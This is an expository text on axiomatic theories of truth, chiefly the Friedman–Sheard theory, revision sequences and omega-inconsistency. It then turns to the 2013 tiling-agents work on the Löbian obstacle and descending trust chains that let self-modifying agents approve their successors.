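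The procedure starts with any set X_0 of sentences, treated as a guess about which sentences are true. At stage 0, the arithmetical symbols have their usual meaning over the ordinary natural numbers, and Tr applies to exactly the members of X_0. The sentences that are true under this interpretation form a new set X_1, and at stage 1 Tr applies to exactly those. The sentences true at stage 1 form X_2, and so on. Tr⌜A⌝ therefore holds at stage k + 1 exactly when A held at stage k.

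Suppose X_0 is empty. The sentence 2 + 2 = 4 holds at stage 0, but "2 + 2 = 4 is true" does not, because Tr applies to nothing yet. That second sentence holds from stage 1 on, and the sentence that says it is true holds from stage 2 on. The liar sentence λ holds at stage 0, because Tr does not apply to it, and fails at stage 1, because Tr now does. It holds again at stage 2 and keeps alternating.

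### Why FS is consistent and its arithmetic is true

Friedman and Sheard proved their theory consistent using a sequence of this kind that starts from the empty set. Halbach (1994), in *A System of Complete and Consistent Truth*, worked out in detail how FS is related to the revision stages.

First, all the axioms hold at every stage from stage 1 onwards. X_1 is the set of sentences true under one classical interpretation, so it contains exactly one of A and ¬A, and it contains a conjunction exactly when it contains both parts. It contains "for all n, A(n)" exactly when it contains every instance, because each ordinary number has a numeral. The same is true of X_2, X_3 and so on. The induction axioms hold too, even those that mention Tr, because induction over the ordinary numbers works for any property.

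Second, each use of necessitation requires at most one more revision. If A holds from stage k onwards, then A belongs to X_{k+1} and every later set, so Tr⌜A⌝ holds from stage k + 1 onwards. Co-necessitation requires no more revisions, because if Tr⌜A⌝ holds from stage k + 1 onwards, then A already holds from stage k onwards.

Third, a proof has finitely many lines, so it uses the rules finitely many times. If a proof uses necessitation n times, its conclusion holds from stage n + 1 onwards, whatever the original guess was. Every theorem of FS therefore holds at all finite stages from some point on. Since 0 = 1 holds at no stage, FS does not prove it and so is consistent.

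The argument also shows that FS proves no false arithmetical sentence. Revisions change only what Tr applies to, so a sentence without Tr has the same truth value at every stage as it has in the ordinary numbers. FS therefore differs from PA plus ¬Con(PA), which is ω-inconsistent because it has a false arithmetical axiom.

However, the argument does not produce a stage at which all the theorems of FS hold. Proofs that use necessitation more times may need more revisions, and there is no limit on how many times a proof can use it. McGee's theorem implies that no such stage exists, because a stage where every theorem held would be a standard model of FS.

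### The sentence γ, revision by revision

The sentence γ from McGee's proof shows how this happens. It is equivalent to "for some n, the level-n sentence is not true", where the level-n sentence is γ with n truth predicates in front. Adding a truth predicate to the level-n sentence gives the level-(n + 1) sentence, so γ holds at a stage exactly when at least one sentence above level 0 fails there.

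The table starts from the empty set. The stage called ω comes after all the finite ones.

| Stage | Level 0 (γ) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds | fails | fails | fails | all fail |
| 1 | holds | holds | fails | fails | all fail |
| 2 | holds | holds | holds | fails | all fail |
| 3 | holds | holds | holds | holds | all fail |
| ω | fails | holds | holds | holds | all hold |
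| ω + 1 | holds | fails | holds | holds | all hold |
| ω + 2 | holds | holds | fails | holds | all hold |

At stage 0, Tr applies to nothing, so every level above 0 fails and γ holds. At each later finite stage, a level above 0 holds exactly when the level below it held at the stage before, so each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with a new entry in the first column. That entry is "holds" exactly when some other entry in the row is "fails".

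After k revisions, levels 0 to k hold and all higher levels fail. The lowest failure is at level k + 1, the claim that the level-k sentence is true, and this failure is enough to make γ hold. One more revision makes level k + 1 hold, and the lowest failure is then at level k + 2. So γ holds at every finite stage, but no level keeps failing. This matches FS, which proves that some level is not true and also proves, for each level, that the level is true.

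Stage ω has no stage immediately before it, so the revision rule does not apply. Herzberger's rule for this case puts a sentence in X_ω if it belongs to every X_k from some finite k onwards. The level-n sentence holds from stage n onwards, so it belongs to X_k for every finite k > n, and therefore to X_ω. This is true for every n, so at stage ω Tr applies to the sentences at all levels, which leaves no failure and makes γ false.

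Yet γ belongs to X_ω, because it held at every finite stage. So X_ω contains "some level is not true" and, for every n, "the level-n sentence is true", and is therefore ω-inconsistent. It is still consistent, since any finite number of its members hold together at some finite stage. Halbach and Horsten (2005) say in *The Deflationist's Axioms for Truth* that the theory's ω-inconsistency just reflects the lack of a good model at this limit.

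Several of the FS axioms fail at stage ω. The generalisation principle fails because Tr applies to every instance of "the level-n sentence is true" but not to the generalisation. The negation axiom fails because the liar sentence λ alternates between true and false through the finite stages, so neither λ nor ¬λ gets into X_ω. The axiom for "or" fails because "λ or not λ" counts as true although neither λ nor ¬λ does. The axiom for "some" fails because "some level is not true" counts as true, but "the level-n sentence is not true" does not count as true for any n. A different rule for infinite stages would not help, since no choice of X_ω over the ordinary numbers can make all the theorems of FS hold.

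Revision can continue past ω. At stage ω, γ is the only level that fails. One revision moves that failure to level 1, and γ holds again. Each further revision moves the failure up one level, until at stage ω + ω no failure is left and γ is false once more. In *Revision Revisited*, Horsten, Leigh and colleagues (2012) describe two ways to use the whole infinite sequence to decide which sentences count as true. A sentence is *stably true* if it holds at every stage from some point on. It is *nearly stably true* if, from some point on, it holds at every stage except possibly a finite number after each limit such as ω. γ is nearly stably true but not stably true. All the theorems of FS are also nearly stably true, so the set of nearly stable truths is itself ω-inconsistent. Someone who identifies truth with nearly stable truth therefore faces McGee's problem even without adopting the axioms of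 FS.

### How much FS can prove

Halbach also compared FS with a Tarskian hierarchy that has a separate truth predicate (Tr_0, Tr_1, Tr_2, ...) for each finite level. For each n, he considers the part of FS in which proofs use the truth rules fewer than n times. Roughly, this part proves a translation of everything that the hierarchy proves with its first n predicates. Conversely, the hierarchy's first 2n predicates are enough to prove a translation of everything that this part of FS proves. So FS and the whole finite hierarchy have the same arithmetical theorems.

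So the single truth predicate of FS can replace the truth predicates of all the finite levels. Because FS can prove by induction that every theorem of PA is true, it proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. This strength depends on allowing Tr in the induction axioms. Halbach showed that if induction covers only arithmetical formulas, FS proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not.

The hierarchy can continue past its finite levels, where FS is weaker than KF. KF recovers infinite levels up to an ordinal called ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Michael Sheard's 2001 result that dropping either one of FS's two rules does not weaken the theory.

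Halbach and Horsten build almost the same theory in another way. They start with a theory CT_0 that contains only the truth axioms. They form CT_1 by adding a *global reflection principle* for CT_0, the axiom "every sentence that CT_0 proves is true". They form CT_2 by adding the same axiom for CT_1, and so on. CT is the union of all these theories.

Necessitation is then derivable. If CT_n proves A, arithmetic can prove that it does, and the reflection axiom in CT_{n+1} gives Tr⌜A⌝. Conversely, necessitation yields the reflection axioms, so the two are interchangeable. For CT_0, the proof of reflection shows that each axiom is true and that logical inference preserves truth. A single induction shows that the infinitely many induction axioms are true, and necessitation does the same for the finitely many other axioms. CT with co-necessitation added is FS. When Halbach and Horsten wrote, nobody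 knew whether co-necessitation added any theorems.

So FS amounts to a sequence of theories, each of which proves that the one before is sound. Halbach and Horsten note that adding the axiom "every sentence that FS proves is true" to FS makes it inconsistent. For each n, FS proves the sentence at level n of γ, and arithmetic can verify this for all n at once. By the new axiom, the sentence at every level is therefore true. But FS also proves that the sentence at some level is not true, which is a contradiction.

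### The case against a truth theory with no standard model

The arithmetical theorems of FS are true, but the theory has no standard model, and logicians disagree about how much that should count against it. Leitgeb objects, as we saw, that a truth theory without a standard model cannot be about finite sentences. Da Ré's *Inconsistency, Paraconsistency and ω-Inconsistency* (2018) quotes a similar argument that Eduardo Barrio made in 2010, that an ω-inconsistent theory of truth may not be interpretable as being only about the original theory's objects. We add a truth predicate to arithmetic to discuss arithmetical truth, but the resulting theory does not have the ordinary numbers as a model.

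The complaint is that FS rules out the standard model. Its laws of truth cause this, since the arithmetic it starts from is just PA. PA has nonstandard models too, but it also has the standard model, so a person who uses PA can intend the ordinary numbers.

Barrio and Da Ré, in *Truth without Standard Models*, develop the point into five arguments. One is that in every model of FS, Tr applies to some objects that are not really sentences. Each model contains a "sentence" that consists of γ with a nonstandard number of truth predicates in front, and by the negation axiom, Tr applies either to this object or to its negation. The predicate "is a sentence" also applies to such objects, so FS distorts the theory of syntax that its arithmetic was meant to provide. Barrio and Da Ré add that FS has counterintuitive consequences for sentences about truth, and they doubt that Tr still expresses truth.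 They cite Gupta and Belnap's principle that adding a truth predicate to a language should not disturb the language's logical structure.

The situation is worse in second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of numbers as well as over numbers. On its standard interpretation, second-order arithmetic has only one model, the ordinary natural numbers, up to a relabelling of its elements. Adding the axioms and rules of FS produces a theory with no model.

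### The defence of FS

Halbach and Horsten think that logicians gave up on this theory too quickly after McGee's discovery. They write for deflationists, who regard truth as a logical device for making generalisations, such as "everything PA proves is true", not as a substantial property of sentences. A theory of such a device should be simple, explain the truth of a complex sentence in terms of its parts, and prove many generalisations. It should also work in classical logic and obey the same logic inside the truth predicate as outside it. They accept that no theory can meet all these criteria equally well.

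FS does best on the last requirement. Because of its two rules, it proves A exactly when it proves that A is true. KF is stronger and, unlike FS, has standard models, but it proves the liar sentence and also proves that this sentence is not true. A person who reasons in KF therefore has to assert some sentences while denying that they are true. Leitgeb's list of requirements for a theory of truth includes both a standard interpretation and a match between the sentences a theory proves and those it proves to be true. He argues that a mismatch would suggest that calling a sentence true somehow changes the logic that applies to it.

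Halbach and Horsten also argue that ω-inconsistency does only limited harm to FS. The arithmetical sentences that FS proves are true, and its ω-inconsistency involves only circular sentences such as γ. Our intuitions about these sentences are not much use, and theories of truth generally disagree about them, so nobody can show that any particular sentence FS proves is false. Barrio and Da Ré quote Sheard as holding, similarly, that ω-inconsistency is no serious obstacle to using such a theory.

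This is a good reply to someone who objects to a particular theorem, but the critics object to a combination of theorems. They need no view about γ to do so, because if the levels are the ordinary natural numbers, "some level is not true" and the theorems that call each level true cannot all be correct.

Halbach and Horsten defend FS's lack of a standard model by comparing FS with set theory, which mathematicians accept although they cannot prove, without stronger assumptions, that it has any model. But Halbach and Horsten acknowledge an important difference, since set theory may have a good model, whereas FS provably has no standard one. Their better argument is that any actual proof uses the truth rules finitely many times, so everything in the proof holds at some stage over the ordinary numbers. Users of FS can affirm at any point that everything they have asserted so far is true, but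 not that everything they will ever be able to prove is true.

Despite his earlier defence of FS, Horsten called it "rather unattractive as a truth theory" in a 2012 paper with Leigh, Leitgeb and Philip Welch. They start from the common view that anyone who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to its soundness. Part of this commitment can consistently be added to FS, namely that all its *arithmetical* theorems are true, and adding it yields new arithmetical theorems. But adding that all theorems of FS are true leads to a contradiction. They also give a weaker principle that can consistently be added, though they do not find it very natural. On this principle, for each sentence A, the conditional "if FS proves A, then A is true" counts as true at some finite level.

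They prefer a weaker theory, PosFS. It keeps classical logic, both truth rules, the consistency of truth and modus ponens for truth. It drops the generalisation principle, so McGee's theorem does not apply. It also drops the half of the negation axiom by which ¬A is true whenever A is not. All its theorems are stably true, so a late enough stage of the revision sequence is a standard model of all of them. PosFS is also consistent with the principle that everything it proves is true. But it proves no more arithmetic than PA. It also cannot prove that a true disjunction always has a true disjunct, because its theorems hold at late limit stages, where "λ or not λ" counts as true although neither λ nor ¬λ does. PosFS loses the main benefit of FS, a classical predicate that can stand in for the whole finite hierarchy.

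Another possibility is to divide FS into parts, each with a fixed limit on the number of uses of necessitation, and never combine them. Each part has a standard model, and someone whose proof needs more uses can move to a part with a higher limit. This avoids the ω-inconsistency but restricts the rule "whatever I have proved, I may call true".

Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, makes the related argument that FS does not need nonstandard models. He proposes interpreting FS with the whole sequence of finite stages and counting a sentence as satisfied if it holds from some stage onwards. Every stage uses the ordinary numbers, and there is no last stage at which all the theorems would have to hold together. "Some level of γ is not true" is satisfied because every stage has a level that is not true, although that level is higher each time. "Level 5 is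 true" is satisfied because it holds from stage 6 onwards.

This gives FS an interpretation over the ordinary numbers. But it changes what it means for the theory to be right, because the sequence can satisfy "some n has property P" without satisfying "n has property P" for any n. A critic who wants "some number has property P" to mean that there is a number with that property will not accept this interpretation.

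*Modality and Axiomatic Theories of Truth I* similarly treats FS as an axiomatisation of revision semantics up to ω. It extends the approach to necessity with a theory called Modal Friedman–Sheard and revision sequences that also involve possible worlds.

Yatabe, whose view Barrio and Da Ré discuss, defends ω-inconsistent theories for a different reason. He connects them with co-induction, a method that computer scientists use to define infinite objects. An inductive definition of a list starts with the empty list and adds one item at a time. A co-inductive definition of an infinite stream specifies only how to split the stream into its first item and the stream that remains. Yatabe shows how to treat paradoxical sentences as such streams, and warns that rejecting ω-inconsistent theories of truth would mean rejecting co-induction too. Barrio and Da Ré answer that computer scientists can use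 co-induction whether or not it has a place in a theory of truth.

### ω-inconsistency in other logics

The critics assume that an ω-inconsistent theory has no standard model. This holds in classical logic, but not in every other logic. The best-known exception is STT, a theory of truth in which entailment is not transitive, so A can entail B, and B can entail C, without A entailing C.

STT has three truth values, 1, ½ and 0. Negation swaps 1 and 0 and leaves ½ unchanged. A "for all" sentence takes the lowest value among its instances. A and Tr⌜A⌝ always have the same value, so the full T-schema holds. An argument is valid if, whenever its premises have value 1, at least one conclusion has value 1 or ½. A sentence is therefore a theorem if it never has value 0. The liar sentence λ always has value ½, so both λ and ¬λ are theorems. In classical logic every sentence would then be a theorem,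 but that derivation needs transitivity, which STT lacks.

Cobreros and colleagues wrote in 2013 that McGee's result does not apply to STT, because his argument relies on transitivity. But Fjellstad shows that STT is ω-inconsistent, using a derivation in a system without cut, the rule for chaining entailments together. The result follows more quickly from the truth values. Since A and Tr⌜A⌝ have the same value, every level of γ has the same value as γ, and so does "every level is true". But γ is equivalent to the negation of "every level is true", and in STT's models the two have the same value. A sentence can have the same value as its negation only if that value is ½. So γ, the sentence at each level, and "not every level is true" all have value ½, and all are theorems.

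The numbers in these models are the ordinary ones. "Every level is true" also has value ½, so it is a theorem alongside its negation, and the model needs no extra number. Fjellstad acknowledges that ω-inconsistency is easy to get in a theory that is already inconsistent. For instance, STT proves "λ is true and n = n" for every n, and also proves that this does not hold for every n. In his view, such examples rely only on the existing inconsistency, unlike the derivation that uses γ.

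Fjellstad gives a second derivation without cut, from McGee's own conditions, to show that McGee's original result did not depend on transitivity either. He observes that these conditions match the laws of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, with Tr in place of "it is obligatory that". For example, the consistency of truth corresponds to the principle that obligations do not conflict. Giving up transitivity therefore does not prevent ω-inconsistency, though it can make ω-inconsistency compatible with the standard model, as it does in STT.

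Da Ré reaches the same conclusion about LP, Graham Priest's logic in which some sentences are both true and false. Adding a suitable truth predicate to LP gives an ω-inconsistent theory that keeps the ordinary numbers. He concludes that the usual objections to ω-inconsistency do not apply to theories that are already inconsistent, and he and Barrio limit their own argument to consistent theories.

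Some of those consistent theories are non-classical. The second theory that Barrio and Da Ré criticize uses a logic developed by Jan Łukasiewicz in which a truth value can be any real number from 0 to 1. The liar can then have the value ½, and every instance of the T-schema holds without contradiction. Only sentences with value 1 count as holding, so the theory, unlike STT, does not assert both λ and ¬λ. It is still ω-inconsistent and, like FS, has no standard model.

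Some other logics avoid ω-inconsistency. In *A New Logic for the Naive Theory of Truth*, Middleton (2020) constructs one in which the naive theory of truth, the theory with the unrestricted T-schema, is ω-consistent. His logic lies between intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle, and a weaker system called basic logic. Defenders of FS would object that it gives up classical reasoning, which they wanted to keep. Fjellstad published a further paper on these questions, *A multiplicative ingredient for omega-inconsistency*, in 2025.

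## The tiling agents of 2013 and their endless chain of trust

In the sequence of theories that makes up FS, each theory proves the previous one sound. A self-modifying agent needs the opposite order, because each version has to approve the next, and there should be no last version. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for sequences in this order in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (October 2013). They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building further agents of the same design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

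### One rule for acting and for building

The agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent n reasons in the theory S_n. Let G be the sentence that the agents' goal is achieved. Agent n performs an action b only after it finds a proof in S_n of b → G, where b also stands for the sentence "the agent performs b".

Building another agent is an action too, so the same rule covers it. Before agent 0 builds agent 1, it has to prove that doing so will lead to G. It can read the design of agent 1, and its argument goes like this:

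1. If agent 0 builds agent 1, then agent 1 will perform some action b.
2. Agent 1 performs b only if S_1 proves b → G.
3. So S_1 proves b → G.
4. If S_1 proves b → G, then b → G.
5. So G.

Lines 1 to 3 come from the design. Weaver notes that line 1 needs a guarantee that agent 1 will act, and suggests redefining the goal so that searching exhaustively for a good action and finding none also counts as acceptable. Line 4 is an instance of the trust schema, and the design does not supply it.

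Agent 0 would not need line 4 if it could work out which action agent 1 would take and check that action itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with their Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If a parent can predict each of its successor's choices, the successor is hardly more intelligent than the parent, and there is little reason to build it. The parent may therefore reason about "every action the successor takes" but not about particular actions.

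Another way around line 4 is to give the agent two rules, one for actions in the outside world and one for changes to its own code. The second rule would require only that the modified agent still follows both rules. This avoids the difficulty, but it depends on a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. An agent that is not allowed to make a certain change to itself could build a separate machine with that change.

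Yudkowsky announced the first draft in June 2013 in a post called *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which explains why the model uses proofs. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, for example, an agent would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 rewrites safely. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk at each step, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about it to be useful.

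The post concedes that the model is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". It compares the model to a description of how a player with unlimited computing power would play perfect chess. Such a description is far from a working chess program, but anyone who could not give it would be confused about chess. One commenter objected that AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any single design was unlikely to matter. A reply in the thread said that even a wrong formal model lets researchers state exactly what it fails to do.

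### Why the obvious choices of theory fail

The simplest choice is to give every agent the same theory S. Line 4 then requires S to prove "if S proves b → G, then b → G". By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for actions b for which it already proves b → G. This is the Löbian obstacle in its original setting, and it means the parent can rely on its successor's judgement only about actions that the parent could have approved itself, one at a time. The Vingean principle rules out this kind of case-by-case approval.

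Adding the missing axioms makes the theory inconsistent. Let PA* be PA plus the trust schema for PA* itself. Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) explains the failure with a story about a mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor has proved it. The advisor's proof is that her own advisor had proved it, and so on into an infinite past. Everyone in the line has carefully checked that the previous person uses the same standards of proof, yet nobody has proved the theorem in any other way. If the mathematicians all use PA*, the story translates into a formal proof that PA* is inconsistent. The button agents endlessly leave the task to later agents, much as each mathematician leaves the justification to her advisor.

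Loosening the rule for action does not help either. Suppose we call an action acceptable if it leads to G or if S proves that it is acceptable, and let agents perform any action that S proves acceptable. S can prove from this definition that if S proves an action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves every action acceptable, so the rule lets an agent do anything.

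The next option is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let P_0 be PA, P_1 be PA plus the trust schema for P_0, P_2 be PA plus the trust schema for P_1, and so on. These theories are all sound. An agent that uses P_5 can build one that uses P_4, which can build one that uses P_3, but the agent that uses P_0 cannot approve a successor even as strong as PA. An agent whose theory combines every P_k still has to choose a particular k for its successor, and then only k more steps remain. Extending the sequence through larger infinite ordinals does not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

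The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new branches after each cut, and the player eventually wins with any strategy. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. P_1 proves the general statement because it can show that PA proves each case, and its axioms let it infer the conclusions of those proofs. A parent that uses P_1 would build a child that cannot prove the general statement.

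### A chain with no bottom

To avoid running out, we can let the theories descend forever. Let S_n be PA plus the trust schema for S_{n+1}, for every n. Each theory refers to the next, and there is no last theory to start from. The diagonal lemma still makes the definition possible, because a formula that lists the axioms of every S_n can refer to its own code. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, writes up a result by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

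The sequence exists, but all its theories are inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explain this by shifting proofs along the chain. Suppose S_0 has a proof of 0 = 1. Adding one to every index in the proof turns the axiom "if S_1 proves φ, then φ" into "if S_2 proves φ, then φ", which is an axiom of S_1, so the shifted proof is a proof of 0 = 1 in S_1. S_0 can prove that this always works, so it proves "if S_0 is inconsistent, then S_1 is inconsistent". By the trust schema, it also proves that S_1 is consistent. S_0 therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

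We can reach the same conclusion without rewriting any proofs. Let X be the sentence "every S_n is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Every S_n contains PA, so every S_n proves that S_{n+1} is inconsistent.
3. Every S_n also proves that S_{n+1} is consistent, by the trust schema.
4. So every S_n is inconsistent, which is X.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and since PA is sound, X is true.

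The argument can be blocked at line 3. It works inside PA only because PA can prove the general statement that *every* theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein points out that, by a Löbian argument, any chain of this type is inconsistent if PA can prove that statement. But the agents need only its particular cases to build successors. Agent 0 needs to trust S_1, agent 1 needs to trust S_2, and no agent has to prove that the trust continues forever.

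### The repaired chain

Let ψ(n) be the formula "n does not code a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's descending trust chain D_n puts this condition in front of each axiom. D_n is PA plus, for each formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if D_{n+1} proves φ, then φ).

Where φ has a free variable x, the axiom covers every value of x.

If ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each instance by checking one number. D_0 therefore proves ψ(0), drops the condition, and has the whole trust schema for D_1. D_1 does the same for D_2, and so on without end, so each agent can approve the next.

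But "ψ(n) for every n" is the statement that ZFC is consistent, and PA does not prove it. ZFC proves everything that PA does, so if PA proved this statement, ZFC would prove its own consistency. PA therefore cannot use the individual cases to show that every D_n proves D_{n+1} consistent, and line 3 of the argument fails.

The condition has to be about a theory stronger than PA. Suppose we used "n does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1" instead. PA cannot prove this for all n, but, as we saw, it can prove that each instance is provable in PA. So PA could prove that every theory in the chain can remove its own condition, which would restore line 3 and make the chain inconsistent again. With ZFC in the condition, this does not happen, because PA cannot prove that a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC would make PA inconsistent too.

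The theories still get weaker along the chain. If D_1 proves φ, then PA proves that it does, and φ follows in D_0 by the trust schema. D_0 therefore contains D_1 and, likewise, all the later theories. It also proves that D_1 is consistent, which D_1 cannot prove if it is consistent. But every D_n contains PA, so each has the trust schema for a theory that contains PA, and therefore contains P_1. Repeating the argument gives P_2, P_3 and every other finite level of the ladder, so every agent in the chain can prove the hydra theorem.

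In a comment under *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2014), a reader objected that such a sequence could never be useful, because an agent could replace it with the single theory D_0. Fallenstein, who had posted the results, replied that the same objection would apply to every sound theory, since adding a statement of its own consistency always gives a stronger one. More importantly, an agent that uses D_0 can build a successor that uses D_1, but not one that uses D_0.

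### The consistency proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove that the chain is consistent by assuming that it is inconsistent and tracing the error along it. Their proof uses PA^T, which is PA with a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences, Tarski's axioms for that predicate, and induction for formulas that contain it.

1. Suppose D_0 proves 0 = 1. The proof has a first false line.
2. Logic leads only from truths to truths, and the axioms of PA are true. So the first false line is one of the added axioms: "if ψ(0), then if D_1 proves φ, then φ".
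3. A conditional like this is false only if ψ(0) is true, D_1 proves φ, and φ is false.
4. So D_1 also proves a false sentence. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and D_2 proves a false sentence, and so on.
5. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZFC is consistent.

PA^T therefore proves "if D_0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". Suppose D_0 is inconsistent. PA^T could confirm this by a finite check of the proof of a contradiction, so it would prove that ZFC is consistent. But ZFC can define truth for arithmetical sentences and proves everything that PA^T does. ZFC would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, D_0 must be too, and so must every later theory, since D_0 contains them all.

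Fallenstein has a shorter proof for a related chain, and it also works for D_n. The proof works in ZFC and supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Let k be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1. Then PA proves that ψ(k) is false, so D_k has the same theorems as PA. D_{k−1} adds the trust schema for a theory equivalent to PA, so it is equivalent to P_1. Likewise, D_{k−2} is equivalent to P_2, and so on up to D_0, which is equivalent to P_k. ZFC proves that all the P_k are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, D_0 is consistent. This is the contrapositive of the earlier implication.

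In this second proof, if ZFC is inconsistent, the endless chain becomes a finite chain of sound theories. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such k and the chain has no end, but D_0 still proves that it has one.

### What D_0 gets wrong

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found this defect themselves. Their derivation adds to every D_n the assumption that ψ(n) holds for all n, then reuses the shifting argument. The assumption makes the conditions redundant, so a proof can move along the chain again. If the enlarged D_0 proves 0 = 1, then so does the enlarged D_1, which means that D_1 on its own refutes the assumption. Since D_0 trusts D_1, it follows in D_0 that the assumption is false, which contradicts the assumption. This argument can be carried out in the enlarged D_0, which therefore proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent. So D_0 without the assumption proves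 that the assumption is false, meaning that some n codes a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem gives the same result for all the theories at once. Let E be the sentence "some n codes a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1", and let Y be "every D_n proves E".

1. Suppose PA proves Y.
2. Every D_n contains PA, so every D_n proves "D_{n+1} proves E".
3. D_n now considers two cases. If ψ(n) is true, the trust axiom for E gives E. If ψ(n) is false, then n itself codes a proof of 0 = 1, which also gives E.
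4. So every D_n proves E, which is Y.

PA can prove all of this, so it proves "if PA proves Y, then Y". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Y, and Y is true because PA is sound.

Each D_n also proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, so it is ω-inconsistent in the exact sense, with ψ as the formula. It proves E, which is a false Σ1 sentence, so it is not even Σ1-sound. In this respect D_n resembles PA plus ¬Con(PA) rather than FS, but its false sentence follows from the trust that the agents needed and was not added as an axiom.

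D_0 is consistent, so it has models, and E is true in all of them. Each model therefore contains a smallest element c for which ψ(c) is false, and c is larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, the chain ends at D_c, which is just PA. Agent 0 is c steps from the end, agent 1 is c − 1 steps away, and agent 2 is c − 2 steps away. Subtracting an ordinary number from c never leaves an ordinary number, so no actual agent comes within a finite distance of the end.

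If we count everything an agent's theory proves as one of its beliefs, agent 0 believes that its line of successors has a last member, one that cannot approve another agent of the same kind. In fact every agent in the line can approve the next, so agent 0 has a false belief about its own future as well as about set theory. Yet agent 0 can prove of each particular agent that it is not the last.

The false belief could affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent's goal is for someone to press the button at some time, and consider a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and presses the button if it finds one. D_0 proves that the search will succeed, and therefore that running the program achieves the goal. The rule for action allows the agent to start the program and wait. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and nobody presses the button. The rule also allows the agent to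 press the button at once, but it doesn't favour that choice.

Weaver called the chain and parametric polymorphism, a second construction in the same paper, "clever" but said they had "a nonstandard flavor". He thought this was probably unavoidable unless the problem changed fundamentally.

### Can an agent generalise from its own proofs?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claimed that their chain gives an agent "reflectively coherent quantified belief". The problem of achieving such belief comes from a challenge in Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), a paper about how far someone with a given view of the foundations of mathematics can reason. If we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some set, that person should be able to see this too, and then go beyond the set. Someone who wants to say exactly where the person's reasoning stops might answer that the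 person can see that each statement has an acceptable proof, but can't get from there to accepting them all. Weaver found it difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block this step.

In his 2013 paper, Weaver states the problem for a formal theory and attributes the question to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Call a theory S reflectively coherent if it meets this condition for every formula A:

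If S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", then S proves "for every n, A(n)".

This requirement is modest in that it applies only when S has a single proof that all the instances are provable. S need not generalise just because it proves each instance separately, since the instances may hold for no common reason. An example is a claim about the first n digits of π that a computer has to check afresh for each n.

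Weaver proves that no consistent theory with computer-recognisable axioms that contains PA meets the condition. Let S be a theory with such axioms that contains PA, and let A(n) be "n does not code a proof in S of 0 = 1". S can show that it proves every instance of A(n), by the same reasoning as for PA. If S were reflectively coherent, it would therefore prove "for every n, A(n)", which states that S is consistent, and so by Gödel's second theorem S would be inconsistent. Weaver credits the first part of the argument to a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman. In 2005 Weaver could hardly imagine a plausible set of beliefs that failed the condition, but every consistent formal theory of this kind fails it, although a rational person's beliefs need not form such a theory.

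Whether this refutes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's claim depends on whose proofs the agent generalises from. Weaver's condition involves only S and provability in S. D_0 satisfies the assumptions of his proof, so it is not reflectively coherent in his sense. It proves "for every n, D_0 proves that n does not code a contradiction in D_0", but it can't prove that D_0 is consistent.

The chain does give a related property that involves two theories:

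If D_0 proves "for every n, D_1 proves A(n)", then D_0 proves "for every n, A(n)".

This follows directly from the trust schema. For instance, D_0 proves that, for each n, D_1 proves that n does not code a contradiction in D_1. D_0 therefore proves that D_1 is consistent. Weaver's proof does not apply, because D_0 and D_1 are different theories. The claim about quantified belief is therefore correct for what an agent can infer from its successor's proofs, but not for what it can infer from its own.

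The first kind of inference is the one that matters for a tiling agent, but it is less than the 2005 challenge asks for, which is about a person who surveys their own commitments. D_1 is a weaker theory than D_0, so an agent that can generalise only from D_1's proofs has not surveyed everything it accepts. D_1 also proves the false sentence E, so the agent's generalisations from it need not be true.

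Neither Yudkowsky nor Herreshoff appears to have published a reply to this proof. They had a chance to discuss it when Weaver attended the first day of MIRI's December 2013 workshop and gave a tutorial on his paper. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) describes Weaver's paper as a response to the tiling paper and links to one reaction, Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, which discusses a different part of Weaver's work.

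Fallenstein's post is about a simple proposal that Weaver himself considered insufficient. An agent may act if it proves that an action is safe, or proves that this is provable, or proves that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. Fallenstein reports that he and Yudkowsky were sceptical at first. Suppose the agent finds another machine that announces a lemma after proving it at one of these levels, but does not announce which level. The agent can show only that the lemma is provable at some level, and the rule does not let it act on that. So the agent still cannot rely on a machine that reasons exactly as it does.

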